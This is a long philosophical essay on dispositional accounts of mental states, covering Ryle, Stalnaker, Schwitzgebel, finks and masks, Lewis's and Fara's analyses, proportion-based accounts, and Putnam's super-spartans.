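# Mental states as dispositions, and which counterfactuals decide what a system would do

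## What it means to treat a mental state as a disposition

According to dispositionalism, a family of views in the philosophy of mind, to believe, want or feel something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. On such a view, a woman's belief that it is raining consists in tendencies such as to take an umbrella when she goes out, to expect wet streets and to be surprised by a dry pavement. Gilbert Ryle gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1949, and philosophers have since developed versions for belief, desire and attitudes in general.

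People never do most of what they are disposed to do, because the occasion does not come up. A claim about someone's dispositions is therefore mostly a claim about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. What a thing would do depends on its body, where it is and what gets in the way, as well as on the thing itself. A dispositionalist has to say which of these circumstances matter.

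### A fragile glass

*The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick 1999) introduces the vocabulary with a fragile glass, which tends to shatter when something strikes it. Fragility is the disposition, the blow is the trigger, and the shattering is the manifestation. A disposition can exist without ever manifesting, so a glass that sits in a cupboard for a century is fragile the whole time. The glass is fragile because of how its silicon bonds are structured. When a blow warps the glass, some of them break and start a chain reaction of further breakages. Philosophers call such a structure the causal basis of the disposition.

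Dispositions and their causal bases do not correspond one to one. McKitrick notes that a crystal wine glass and an eggshell are both fragile but have very different structures. Conversely, a single structure in metals underlies their ability to conduct both electricity and heat. The glass and the eggshell suggest why dispositions appeal to philosophers of mind. Two creatures with quite different internal structures might share a belief, just as these objects share fragility.

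The glass's fragility corresponds to a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen under a condition that may not actually hold. Here the counterfactual is that if someone struck the glass, it would shatter. Philosophers usually evaluate such a statement by considering the possible situations in which the "if" part holds and that otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. The statement is true if the "then" part also holds in those situations.

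McKitrick warns against treating the counterfactual and the disposition as equivalent. A fragile glass would survive a tap from a feather, or a harder blow if it had supports inside. She adds that the circumstances in which a disposition shows itself include background conditions such as room temperature and gravity. People don't specify these circumstances when they call a glass fragile. The omission matters little with glasses, because people who handle them have similar rooms and blows in mind.

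### Ryle: knowing French and believing that the ice is thin

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked the picture of the mind as a "ghost in the machine", a private inner place where mental events happen and move the body. He thought much of this picture rests on the mistake of treating verbs like "know" and "aspire" as if they described episodes, as "run" and "tingle" do. Nobody knows a fact for two minutes, stops and then resumes. Someone who says that a sleeping man knows French is describing what he would be able to do if he were awake, such as follow a conversation in French, rather than reporting anything going on in him at that moment. Similarly, calling a dry lump of sugar soluble means that it would dissolve if it were put in water.

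Ryle called a statement of this kind an inference-ticket. Someone who knows that John Doe knows French can infer, from the fact that Doe has read a French telegram, that he has understood it. Ryle expected opponents to insist that some hidden process in Doe must make this inference valid. He replied that people find out that someone knows French without first discovering any such process, and that discovering it would only entitle them to predictions they already make. The opponent would then need a further hidden process to justify inferring the first. A defender of causal bases can accept much of this, since people knew that glasses were fragile long before they knew about the silicon bonds that explain why.

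A disposition alone does not explain why something happens when it does. A window pane's brittleness does not explain why it broke at ten in the evening. It broke then because a stone hit it. Likewise, a man passes the salt because he is polite, but he passes it at that moment, to that neighbour, because he heard the neighbour ask.

Unlike solubility, a mental disposition can show itself in many ways. Ryle compared mental dispositions to trades. A grocer has no single activity of "grocing" in the way that a baker has baking. He sells sugar, weighs tea and wraps butter. Ryle thought that philosophers who looked for an inner act of believing made the same mistake as someone who concluded that grocers must do their grocing in private. A man who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells himself and others so, objects when somebody denies it and draws conclusions from it. He also skates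 warily, shudders, pictures accidents and warns other skaters.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, the received view is that Ryle was a behaviourist, someone who reduces all talk of the mind to talk of outward behaviour. Ryle's examples of shuddering and picturing accidents fit that reading badly. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2000) cites them, along with Ryle's mentions of silent soliloquies and tunes in the head, as signs that Ryle wavered.

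Ryle treated the circumstances differently for sugar and for a French speaker. Soluble sugar, he wrote, would dissolve in any water, anywhere, at any time. He began to describe the French speaker in the same way, then took it back. A man can still know French, he allowed, if he fails to respond in it when he is drunk, asleep or in a panic, or if he can't follow a highly technical treatise. He need only "ordinarily cope pretty well with the majority of ordinary" tasks. Ryle considered this vagueness harmless, and for everyday purposes it is, but he gave no rule for telling ordinary conditions from the others.

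### Stalnaker: belief and desire together

A belief disposes a person to do something in particular only in combination with what the person wants. Roderick Chisholm raised this objection to behavioural accounts in 1957. In Schwitzgebel's retelling, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railroad terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up and has a reasonable idea of how to get there.

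In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker (1984) defined desire and belief in terms of each other. Someone desires that P if she is disposed to do things that would tend to make P true "in a world in which one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true". She believes that P if she is disposed to do things that would tend to satisfy her desires, whatever they are, in a world where P and her other beliefs were true. Suppose a woman walks to a fridge that she doesn't know is empty. She gets no beer, but she would have if her beliefs had been true, so her walk can express a desire for beer together with a belief that there is beer in the fridge.

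The definitions mention a hypothetical world only to identify what her actions aim at. They don't specify the conditions under which she must be disposed to act. For example, whether she would have to walk to the fridge if her leg were broken depends on how we interpret the word "disposed" in Stalnaker's formula.

Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), a blog post on a paper by Graham Oddie, quotes another kind of objection from Oddie. A malevolent demon plants a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach that he believes he can turn on. He seems to fit the definition of desiring that radios be on, but if he takes no pleasure in the result and sees no point in it, it is far from clear that he wants them on. One natural reply is that Radioman has only one of the many dispositions that come with wanting the radio on. Someone who wanted it on would also,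 for instance, be annoyed to find the batteries flat and look forward to the programme.

### Schwitzgebel: the dispositional stereotype

Schwitzgebel's account of belief relies on stereotypes, by which he means clusters of properties that people are apt to associate with a thing. Stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger, though a tiger without stripes or with three legs is still a tiger. A dispositional stereotype is a cluster made up only of dispositions. To be hot-tempered is to match one well enough, by tending to flare up at small provocations, to cool off slowly, and so on. Schwitzgebel claims that to believe something is likewise to match a dispositional stereotype well enough.

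Eric Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the dispositions that go with it are behavioural, such as saying so when the subject comes up, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, or offering one to a thirsty guest. Others are what he calls phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as saying silently to oneself that there is beer in the fridge, or feeling surprise on finding none. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter mental states that can't be fully described in terms of experience, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Many dispositions mix these kinds. For example, the disposition to search the shelves anxiously when the beer seems to have run out involves both behaviour and feeling.

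No single disposition on the list is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Someone with all of them has the belief, and someone with none of them lacks it. For anyone in between, the description fits better the more of the dispositions they have and the more central those dispositions are. Schwitzgebel regards this as a strength of the account. To show why, he describes Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when talking about a man. It is fair to say she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Madrid. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described how she would speak and react in all these situations, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

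Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, extends the account to desiring, fearing, loving, trusting and other attitudes, though he concedes that some carry extra conditions. For example, nobody can know something false. The main rival view is that believing something means having a representation of it stored in one's head, in a metaphorical "Belief Box". To challenge this view, he imagines Andi, whose Belief Box contains the sentence that giraffes are born six feet tall, but who shows no sign of believing it. When asked, she says that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, and she would be astonished if a zookeeper corrected her. In the opposite case, visitors from the star Beta Hydri trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, daydream about going home laden with it, and feel a pleasant swelling in the shoulders when a trade succeeds. People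 would say that the visitors value molybdenum above gold, even without knowing anything about what is inside them.

Someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations can answer that a sentence with no influence on Andi's speech or expectations is not in her Belief Box, because being in the box means having that influence. This seems right, but it makes the representational view depend on dispositions too. Both sides must then say when the influence has to show. Schwitzgebel writes that a disposition concerns what would occur "across a range of relevant, normal conditions", and he allows for cases in which something excuses a failure.

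### Functionalism and the same question

Functionalists hold that a state's causal role makes it a pain or a belief. This view is similar to dispositionalism, but a dispositionalist describes what a state would lead to, while a functionalist also describes what would lead to the state. For example, pinches, heat and injury tend to cause pain, which in turn tends to cause groaning, disrupted thought and avoidance.

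Sydney Shoemaker, for one, brought in causes because he wanted to define every mental state without using any mental vocabulary. Chisholm's point rules this out for anyone who relies on behavioural dispositions alone, because the definitions of belief and desire each have to mention the other. Shoemaker and David Armstrong therefore hoped to characterise the whole network of mental states at once, through the physical inputs and outputs at its edges. Schwitzgebel, however, is content to explain one belief with the help of others, so he sees no need to bring in causes.

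Functionalists must still say which circumstances determine what a mental state would cause. They describe roles with phrases like "apt to cause", and whether a state is apt to cause groaning depends on the body and its surroundings. Suppose an injury has cut the nerves to a patient's throat. A functionalist may say that her pain would cause groans if the nerves were intact, but must then explain why intact nerves are the condition to consider. Or the functionalist may include the body and its surroundings in the role, as wide functionalists do, but must then specify which body and which surroundings.

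### Do a thing's dispositions depend on its surroundings?

A property of a thing is intrinsic if any exact duplicate of the thing must share it, wherever the duplicate is, and extrinsic otherwise. A coin's shape is intrinsic, for example, but its being in somebody's pocket is extrinsic. Many philosophers, including David Lewis, have taken all dispositions to be intrinsic. Lewis held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He had to specify the same laws because under different ones, a duplicate of a fragile glass might bend and spring back when struck.

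McKitrick argues, however, that a thing can lose a disposition without changing internally. Her clearest example is vulnerability, which seems to be a disposition because a thing can be vulnerable without currently being harmed. If someone builds a fortress around it, it stops being vulnerable, though nothing inside it has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists further examples from her later work, including weight and visibility. The same suitcase presses a scale down less on the Moon than on Earth, and a statue behind a new wall is no longer visible from the street. Shoemaker had already pointed out that a key loses its disposition to open his front door when someone changes the lock.

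Those who think that dispositions are intrinsic can redescribe such cases. They may say that the key only ever had the disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps whatever happens to the door. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, argues that defining dispositions as intrinsic is simpler than McKitrick's definition and agrees better with how she and Lewis define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". He adds that, intuitively, an object would have its dispositions even in a world that contained nothing else. This is convincing for fragility but less so for vulnerability. One can call a lone city vulnerable because it would come to harm if there were an attacker, but by the same reasoning a walled city is vulnerable too, because it would come to harm if it were attacked without its wall. This removes the difference between a protected city and an exposed one. The encyclopedia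 article concludes that not all dispositions are intrinsic.

Anyone who wants mental dispositions to be intrinsic can still redescribe them by including the brain's connections in the condition. Wherever a brain is, it has the disposition to raise an arm if someone connects it to an arm in the usual way. But it also has the disposition to do something quite different if someone connects it in another way. Both dispositions are intrinsic, and there is one for every possible connection, so a philosopher who hopes to determine mental states from them still has to say which ones matter.

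"Dispositional externalism" is a convenient label, though not an established one, for the view that a mental state is a set of dispositions and that a system's dispositions depend partly on things outside it. What counts as outside depends on what we take the system to be. If the system is a whole person, the outside begins at the skin, but if it is a brain, the rest of the body is also outside.

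A more familiar externalism concerns what thoughts are about. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a liquid with a different chemical make-up, which nobody in 1750 could tell from water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives the usual conclusion that an Earthling and his physical duplicate on Twin Earth have different beliefs when each says "water quenches thirst", because the beliefs concern different liquids. The two men make the same movements and sounds, but their surroundings affect the content of their beliefs. In dispositional externalism, surroundings affect what a system would do, and through that whether it has the state at all. A person can accept one thesis and reject the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy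 of Mind and Language* reports that Tim Crane argued against a similar thought experiment of Tyler Burge's because the two men in it have all the same dispositions to behave, and so must have thoughts with the same content. The two theses are harder to separate if one describes responses by their objects. Schwitzgebel points out that only the man from Earth is disposed to regard a glass of water as the same stuff he drank as a child.

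### The schema

The accounts of Ryle, Stalnaker and Schwitzgebel, and functionalist accounts so far as they concern what a state would lead to, fit a common pattern. Call the body and environment to which a system is connected, or to which someone imagines it connected, its setting. Call the list of triggers and responses that go with a mental state M the profile of M. Then:

*A system is in state M if, for enough of the trigger-response pairs in M's profile, it would give the response to the trigger in the settings that count.*

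For the belief about the beer, one pair of trigger and response is wanting a beer and going to the fridge, and another is finding the fridge empty and feeling surprised. "Enough" is vague, but the case of Ellen suggests that this is tolerable, since we can always describe the pairs one by one instead. This doesn't help with "the settings that count", because a description of how someone would respond to each trigger already assumes a body and a place, and choosing different settings may change every response. Ryle wrote "ordinarily" at this point and Schwitzgebel wrote "normal", but neither word comes with a rule for applying it to a system whose body or surroundings are in question.

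## Why a disposition is not a single "if" statement

Ryle wrote that soluble sugar would dissolve if someone put it in water. For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that this was all there is to being soluble. The general version of their view is the simple conditional analysis:

*A thing is disposed to give response R to trigger C if and only if it would give R if C occurred.*

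In *Dispositions and modals*, Anthony quotes W. V. Quine's version, on which a fragile thing is one that would break if someone struck it smartly. In the 1930s, Rudolf Carnap considered using the plain "if" of logic, which makes an "if" statement true whenever its first part is false. By that definition, Anthony's computer is soluble, because nobody has ever put it in a solvent. The counterfactual "would" in Quine's version avoids this result, because the computer would not dissolve if someone did put it in a solvent.

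The simple analysis implies that anything with the disposition would respond to the trigger, and that anything that would respond has the disposition. Both claims have counterexamples.

### Finks

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. B. Martin devised the first counterexamples to the simple analysis in 1957 but published them only in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that detects the touch of a conductor and instantly makes the wire live. If a conductor touched this wire, current would flow, so the simple analysis implies that the wire is already live, but it isn't.

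The device can also run in reverse. A reverse fink makes a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. No current would flow, so the simple analysis implies that the wire is dead, even though it is live until a conductor touches it. In both cases the trigger changes whether the wire has the disposition, and the counterfactual describes the wire only after that change. Fuses are an everyday example of reverse finks, as George Molnar pointed out.

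A reverse fink can take time to act if the response it prevents also takes time. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, gave the example of electrocution, which requires a certain power for a certain time. If a wire is disposed to electrocute anyone who touches it, an ordinary circuit-breaker can cut the current soon enough that a person who touches it survives. This example answers an objection about timing. If a reverse fink takes even a moment to stop a live wire from conducting, some current should flow into a conductor touching the wire. If it takes no time at all, it is unlike anything in nature, and we shouldn't put much trust in our intuitions about it.

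Another defense of the simple analysis is that we have described the wires incorrectly. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen argue that attaching a fink to a thing changes its dispositions, so the wire with the electro-fink really is live. Lewis's reply is a story about two identical glasses from the same production line. A sorcerer is fond of one and has resolved to toughen it with a spell the instant anything strikes it. Lewis holds that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, so the sorcerer's glass is as fragile as the other, even though it would not break if struck. This is hard to deny, since the sorcerer has not yet done anything to the glass.

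Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, accepts the counterexamples but thinks philosophers have misunderstood what they refute. In his view, they show that the ordinary word "live" doesn't mean the same as the counterfactual, but they don't show this about the philosopher's phrase "disposed to conduct electricity when touched". Even if he is right, this would not help a dispositionalist about the mind much, because "believes" and "wants" are ordinary words too.

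### Masks and antidotes

A fink changes the thing itself, but in 1992 Mark Johnston described a kind of interference that doesn't. Someone wraps a fragile cup in packing material and then drops it. The cup doesn't break, but it is still just as fragile. Johnston said that the packing masks the cup's disposition to break.

Alexander Bird's antidotes, from 1998, are similar but can come after the trigger. A man swallows a poison, then takes the antidote in time and lives. The poison was still disposed to kill anyone who swallowed it. Philosophers of mind have used the same idea to explain how a person can be in a mental state without showing it.

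A thing can also give the response without having the disposition, which is the reverse of masking. Lewis describes a Hater of Styrofoam who recognises the sound of a styrofoam dish being struck and tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. With him nearby, the dish would break if someone struck it, yet it seems wrong to call it fragile. Lewis suggests that a fragile thing has to break through a certain direct and standard process, but adds that we don't require this of every disposition. For example, HIV kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections, and we still call it a lethal virus.

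Adding "other things being equal" to the simple analysis helps with these cases only if we can say which things must be equal. A fragile cup would then be one that would break if someone dropped it, other things being equal. The clause can't just require common conditions, because the things that interfere are often common too. People routinely pack their fragile belongings, and most houses have fuses. But if the clause excludes whatever might stop the cup from breaking, the analysis becomes trivial, since any cup would break if nothing stopped it from breaking.

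Yli-Vakkuri's *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions* (2010) explains why Martin thought this problem was unavoidable. All the possible finks and antidotes seem to have just one thing in common, which is that they let a thing have the disposition while the counterfactual is false, or lack it while the counterfactual is true. To know which cases to exclude, we would already have to know which things have the disposition.

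### Lewis's repair

Lewis thought that a more careful "if" statement could still work if it mentioned the disposition's causal basis. His definition, slightly reworded, is this:

*A thing is disposed at time t to give response R to trigger C if and only if it has at t some intrinsic property B that meets the following condition. For some later time t′, if the thing underwent C at t and retained B until t′, then C and the thing's having B would together cause it to give R, and no other intrinsic property of the thing would be needed to complete the cause.*

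Lewis's definition handles reverse finks by requiring that the thing retain B. In the example of the live wire with the circuit-breaker, B is the electrical state that makes the wire live. If someone touched the wire, it would soon lose B, but if someone touched it and it retained B, it would electrocute them. These statements can both be true because the second is about a more far-fetched situation, in which the circuit-breaker somehow fails to change the wire. The definition uses only the second statement, so it correctly implies that the wire is disposed to electrocute people.

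The last part of the definition is needed to classify the dead wire with the electro-fink correctly. Lewis added it because of a problem that Martin had pointed out to him. Suppose the wire is copper. If someone touched it, the fink would make it live, and its being copper would be one of the causes of the current. If any cause were enough, being copper could serve as B and the dead wire would count as live. But copper doesn't carry a current without the right electrical state, which the dead wire lacks until the fink acts. So its being copper is not the complete cause, and the wire counts as dead.

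Lewis required B to be intrinsic so that things do not get dispositions from their protectors. For example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but his very big brother would hurt anyone who bothered him. Lewis thinks the disposition to hurt such people belongs to the brother, because its basis is in the brother. When the fink is inside the thing itself, Lewis accepts the odd consequence of his definition that a glass with a built-in mechanism that toughens it on impact is disposed both to break and not to break when struck.

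When we ask whether a fragile glass would break if struck, we have to hold fixed the basis of its fragility and let the rest of the glass change in the usual way. Lewis points out that holding all of its intrinsic properties fixed would be far too much, because a glass that stayed exactly the same inside could not bend or vibrate, so it wouldn't break under any blow.

However, the repair does not help with masks. The cup in the packing material keeps its molecular structure all the way to the floor, so it meets the requirement to retain B, but it still doesn't break. Lewis's definition excludes cases where the cup's internal structure changes, but not cases where something outside the cup stops it from breaking.

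Lewis discussed masks only briefly. He suggested making the trigger more precise, so that a poison is something disposed to kill when someone swallows it without its antidote. He thought that describing poisons this way and saying that antidotes mask them might be just two ways of recording the same facts. The 2006 version of the encyclopedia article replies that we can still ask about the disposition to kill when swallowed, whatever "poison" means. A substance with this disposition won't kill someone who has already taken an antidote, though nothing about the substance has changed.

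The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Lewis's answer conflicts with what he said about the sorcerer. Suppose he says that the packed cup is disposed to break when dropped without its packing, but not disposed to break when dropped. An identical cup without packing clearly is disposed to break when dropped. The two cups are then duplicates with different dispositions, which Lewis had said was impossible.

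### Fara: dispositions with permissible exceptions

Michael Fara argued in his dissertation, *Dispositions and Their Ascriptions* (2001), that no account of dispositions in terms of conditionals could be correct. In a later paper he gave a simple reason why "is disposed to" doesn't work like "if". If it's true that a cup will break if it falls, and it does fall, then it must break. But a cup that is disposed to break when it falls can fall without breaking, because somebody packed it in padding.

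Fara thought that a statement about a disposition works more like a habitual, a sentence such as "John walks to school", which can be true even if John gets a lift when the weather is bad. On Fara's account, a thing is disposed to give response R when condition C holds if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it gives R when C holds. Requiring an intrinsic property excludes coincidences. It may happen to rain whenever a certain man leaves his house, but nothing about him explains this, so he has no disposition to make it rain.

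The poison then kills when swallowed in the same sense that John walks to school, and the man with the antidote is an exception. Fara proposed that a habitual sentence like these is true if every exception to it is permissible, having rejected a definition based on what normally happens. If nobody has ever tested the object, we look for exceptions in the closest possible situations where somebody does. Otherwise "this toaster oven crushes oranges when it's switched on" would be true of any toaster oven that nobody had switched on, since there would be no exceptions.

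Yli-Vakkuri shows that Fara's account brings us back to "other things being equal". It requires that every case in which the cup would fall without breaking is a permissible exception. That is logically the same as requiring that, in every case that is not a permissible exception, the cup would break if it fell. So the account is still an "if" statement that excludes some cases, and we still need to know which ones. Yli-Vakkuri thinks the answer depends on the speaker's intentions.

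Yli-Vakkuri thinks we can't take habituals as already understood and leave out the theory of exceptions. If a guardian always steps in to save a fragile vase, it seems false that the vase breaks when struck, and Fara's account would then imply that the vase isn't fragile. I think this is right, and it means that using habituals only replaces the question of which conditions are normal with the question of which exceptions to permit.

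Rooij and Schulz (2021) develop Fara's idea in *Natural Kinds and Dispositions*. On their account, a thing has a disposition if it belongs to a natural kind whose members show the response under the relevant condition. This seems to help with the guardian, because other vases of the same kind break even if this one never does. But we then have to decide which kind to look at, and how to treat other members that people have packed or put on soft floors.

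### The proportion account

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) let exceptions count against a disposition without ruling it out. They first argue that making the trigger more precise, as Lewis suggested for poisons, doesn't work. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* goes through their argument. Suppose being fragile means being disposed to break in a fall from exactly one metre, on Earth, through ordinary air, onto a surface of a stated hardness. A sturdy concrete block with one weak spot might shatter in such a fall if it landed on that spot at just the wrong angle, but the block isn't fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass might break in every fall except one very particular kind, and it would still be fragile.

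Manley and Wasserman also observe that one thing can be more fragile than another, whereas a counterfactual is either true or false. Their own account allows for degrees:

*A thing is disposed to give response R to trigger C if and only if it would give R in a suitable proportion of C-cases.*

A C-case is a specific way the trigger might occur, such as a particular fall from a particular height onto a particular floor. The packed cup is fragile because it would break in many other falls, most of them without packing. The concrete block isn't fragile, because it would survive nearly all falls. One cup is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of C-cases.

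Vetter argues that each case has to be a complete possible course of events. Imagine an object that has a 1% chance of surviving any kind of fall. No kind of fall would definitely break it, so if we count kinds of falls, the proportion in which it would break is zero, even though the object is obviously fragile. If we count complete courses of events instead, it breaks in about 99% of them.

The account does seem to handle finks and masks, but it needs a way of measuring proportions. Suppose that a vase breaks in 90% of falls on stone and 10% of falls on carpet, and that these are the only floors we need to consider. If a fraction *w* of the total weight goes to falls on stone, then the share of cases in which the vase breaks is

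0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.1 + 0.8*w*.

With equal weights, the vase breaks in 50% of falls. That rises to 82% if nine falls in ten are on stone, and drops to 18% if only one in ten is. Vetter suggests that in everyday contexts a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70% of the cases where someone drops it. By that standard, the vase is fragile only if at least three quarters of the falls are on stone.

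The weights can also change which of two things is more fragile. Suppose a second vase breaks in 60% of falls on stone and 30% of falls on carpet.

| Share of falls on stone | First vase breaks | Second vase breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 82% | 57% |

The vases are the same in every row, but the first is more fragile if more than 40% of the falls are on stone, and otherwise the second is.

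We can't avoid this by giving every possible fall the same weight. There are infinitely many possible falls on each floor, and the encyclopedia article notes that most such infinite sets have the same size, so counting them doesn't give a proportion. It's also unclear what equal weighting would be. Stone gets half the weight if we divide the floors into stone and carpet, but three quarters if we divide them into marble, slate, granite and carpet, and the vase now breaks in 70% of cases.

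The account also needs a standard for what counts as a suitable proportion. Vetter asks, "suitable for what?" If fragility is a tendency to break when dropped, 70% may be about right. If it is a tendency to break in any situation, an ordinary glass may break in fewer than 1% of cases, since in most of them it is standing safely in a cupboard. She suggests that we might drop the trigger and treat "fragile" as close in meaning to "can break", with a uniformly low threshold. This would make the threshold less arbitrary, but we would still have to decide how much weight to give situations in which the glass is safe.

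### Does context supply the weights?

Manley and Wasserman say that the context of a conversation sets the threshold, much as it sets how tall someone has to be to count as tall. One can say the same about the weights. When a family with a stone hall asks whether the vase is fragile, falls on stone get most of the weight. If they are about to move to a fully carpeted house, the answer may be different.

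There is some experimental support for this. *Context-dependence of dispositional ascriptions* proposes that people judge how strong a disposition is by adding up how intensely the thing would respond in various situations, with each situation weighted by its relevance:

strength = Σ (relevance of situation × intensity of response in it).

The researchers tested this in three experiments on judgments of vulnerability, fragility, flammability and solubility. In the first, people judged a disposition to be stronger when it would manifest in actual situations than when it would manifest only in possible ones. In the second, they judged it stronger when it would manifest in situations that somebody intended to bring about, and in the third, when it would manifest in high-stakes situations.

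These results suggest that people don't have a fixed set of conditions in mind when they call something fragile. The third result also suggests that they aren't only estimating how often a vase would break, because high stakes don't make it break any more often.

The first result also seems to conflict with Anthony's rule that, if dispositions are intrinsic, we should consider the same range of possibilities for any two exact duplicates, wherever they are. Under this rule, the actual floor beneath a vase would get no extra weight. But if people do give extra weight to actual situations, they may well call a vase in a stone hall more fragile than its duplicate in a carpeted bedroom. Anthony could reply that people are then talking about the risk to the vase rather than its fragility. Even with his rule, though, we need to say what share of the common range of possibilities involves stone floors.

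So even within a context, the choice is left to the speakers, whose plans and worries determine the weights. This is fine for vases. Two people who disagree about whether a vase is fragile can agree on how often it breaks on each kind of floor, and then they have nothing left to argue about. Schwitzgebel takes much the same attitude to Ellen's belief about Spanish nouns. This attitude is much harder to take to pain, because whether a patient is in pain doesn't seem to depend on what the people around her are planning or worried about.

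## People whose behaviour does not show their state

People, unlike glasses, wires and poisons, often have reasons to conceal their dispositions. They lie about what they believe and hide what they feel, and sometimes they can't move or speak. In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers concluded from such cases that mental states could not be dispositions to behave.

### Super-spartans

Logical behaviourists first hoped to translate all talk of the mind into talk of behaviour. By the 1960s they had retreated to the weaker claim that the meaning of the word "pain" makes a statement such as "she is in pain" imply at least something about behaviour. Putnam (1965) argued in *Brains and Behavior* that the statement has no such implication.

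Putnam compared pain to a disease. After scientists found the virus that causes polio, doctors decided that some patients with every symptom had never had polio. He took this to show that "polio" had always meant whatever normally causes the symptoms, rather than the symptoms. Pain likewise normally causes wincing and groaning, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

Putnam then imagined a community of super-spartans, adults who have trained themselves for years not to wince, scream or grit their teeth. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone. They may admit to it, but always in a pleasant voice, even when in agony. Because a behaviourist might point out that their children still cry, Putnam supposed that, after millions of years, the children are born already speaking the language, knowing the multiplication table and believing that one must not show pain.

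Putnam's super-super-spartans never mention pain, and they pretend not to know the word. One may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and then that screaming would disgrace his family, but he gives no sign of either thought. Putnam argued that if this story is coherent, then nothing about behaviour follows from the statement that someone is in pain, "not even a behavioral statement with a 'normally' or a 'probably' in it".

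A behaviourist could object that the story is empty, because nobody could tell super-super-spartans from people who feel nothing. Putnam answered that nobody could do so by their behaviour, but that there are other ways. Scientists might discover brain waves that decode into people's unspoken thoughts, in coherent English, and find that the same decoding works on super-super-spartans.

### The planet PureWater

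Eric Schwitzgebel objects that a parallel argument would show that solubility isn't a disposition. He imagines a planet, PureWater, that has only one small patch of water, which the inhabitants are determined to keep pure. They have invented membranes that close around anything that falls in, and beams that knock stray molecules back into place. Sugar cubes never dissolve there, but solubility is still a disposition to dissolve. The membranes and beams interfere with that disposition. In the same way, a super-super-spartan's desire to hide his pain masks his disposition to groan, as packing material masks a cup's disposition to break.

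The disagreement depends on what "normally" means. If it means "usually", then super-super-spartans in pain do not normally groan, and Putnam is right. But sugar on PureWater does not usually dissolve either, so a dispositionalist has to mean something like "when nothing interferes". Putnam himself describes a super-spartan for whom the interference stops. This man converts to our way of life and begins to show pain as we do, though he says his pains are no worse than before.

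If we take away the membranes and beams on PureWater, we are left with sugar in water. However, we can't take away all of a person's desires to see what pain does by itself, because someone with no desires might do nothing to relieve it. The convert behaves as he does partly because he now has desires like ours. A dispositionalist about pain must therefore explain why our desires are the right background and the super-spartans' desires count as interference.

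Schwitzgebel doesn't have to explain this, because he accepts a dispositional account only of belief and other attitudes, not of pain. For belief, he can also rely on dispositions that are not behavioural. Someone who keeps a belief secret all her life would still say it silently to herself, and would be surprised to learn it was false.

### The objection from Chisholm and Geach

Even in people who hide nothing, a belief leads to particular behaviour only in combination with desires. Chisholm and Peter Geach both raised this objection in 1957. In *Perceiving*, Chisholm gave the example of Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. Suppose we try to define this expectation without mental terms, by saying that Jones is in a bodily state that would be satisfied if he met her there or upset if he did not. The definition fails if he meets his aunt but takes her for somebody else,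 so we have to add that he recognises her. If he thinks that the station is the bus terminal, he may be surprised to meet her there, so we have to add something about where he believes he is. If he has more pressing things to do, he may not care whether she comes, so we have to mention his desires. Each addition uses the kind of mental term that the definition was meant to avoid.

Replacing these terms with more dispositions to behave doesn't help. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, illustrates this with the belief that it is raining. This belief can't simply be a disposition to use an umbrella, because a man who enjoys getting wet may know that it is raining and leave his at home. We could add "unless he wants to get wet", but a behaviourist has to define that desire too, presumably as a disposition to go out in the rain without an umbrella. The man who believes that it is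 raining is then disposed to use an umbrella unless he is disposed not to, so the definition is uninformative.

The objection also still applies if we give up the simple conditional analysis. We could then say that a man who refuses to tell us what he believes is still disposed to tell us, even though he wouldn't. Schlosser replies in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that this removes the counterexample but doesn't answer the objection, because the way beliefs and desires work together is part of what each of them is. An account of belief that leaves out desire is therefore incomplete.

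People whose behaviour does not show their state are a serious problem for philosophers who want to replace talk of the mind with talk of behaviour. Carnap thought that every statement in psychology describes physical behaviour. As Owens explains his view, to say that Bob wants an apple is to say that he will accept one if someone offers it, agree that he wants one, and so on. But Bob may refuse the apple because he thinks it is rotten, and Carnap can't mention what Bob thinks without translating that into a description of behaviour too.

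Functionalists avoid the circle by describing the whole network of mental states at once. Lewis showed in 1972 how to do this with variables in place of the mental terms. Schlosser gives a simplified definition of pain, which in words is:

*S is in pain if and only if there are internal states x₁, x₂ and x₃ such that bodily damage tends to cause x₁, x₁ tends to cause wincing and moaning, x₁ tends to cause x₂ and x₃, and S is in x₁.*

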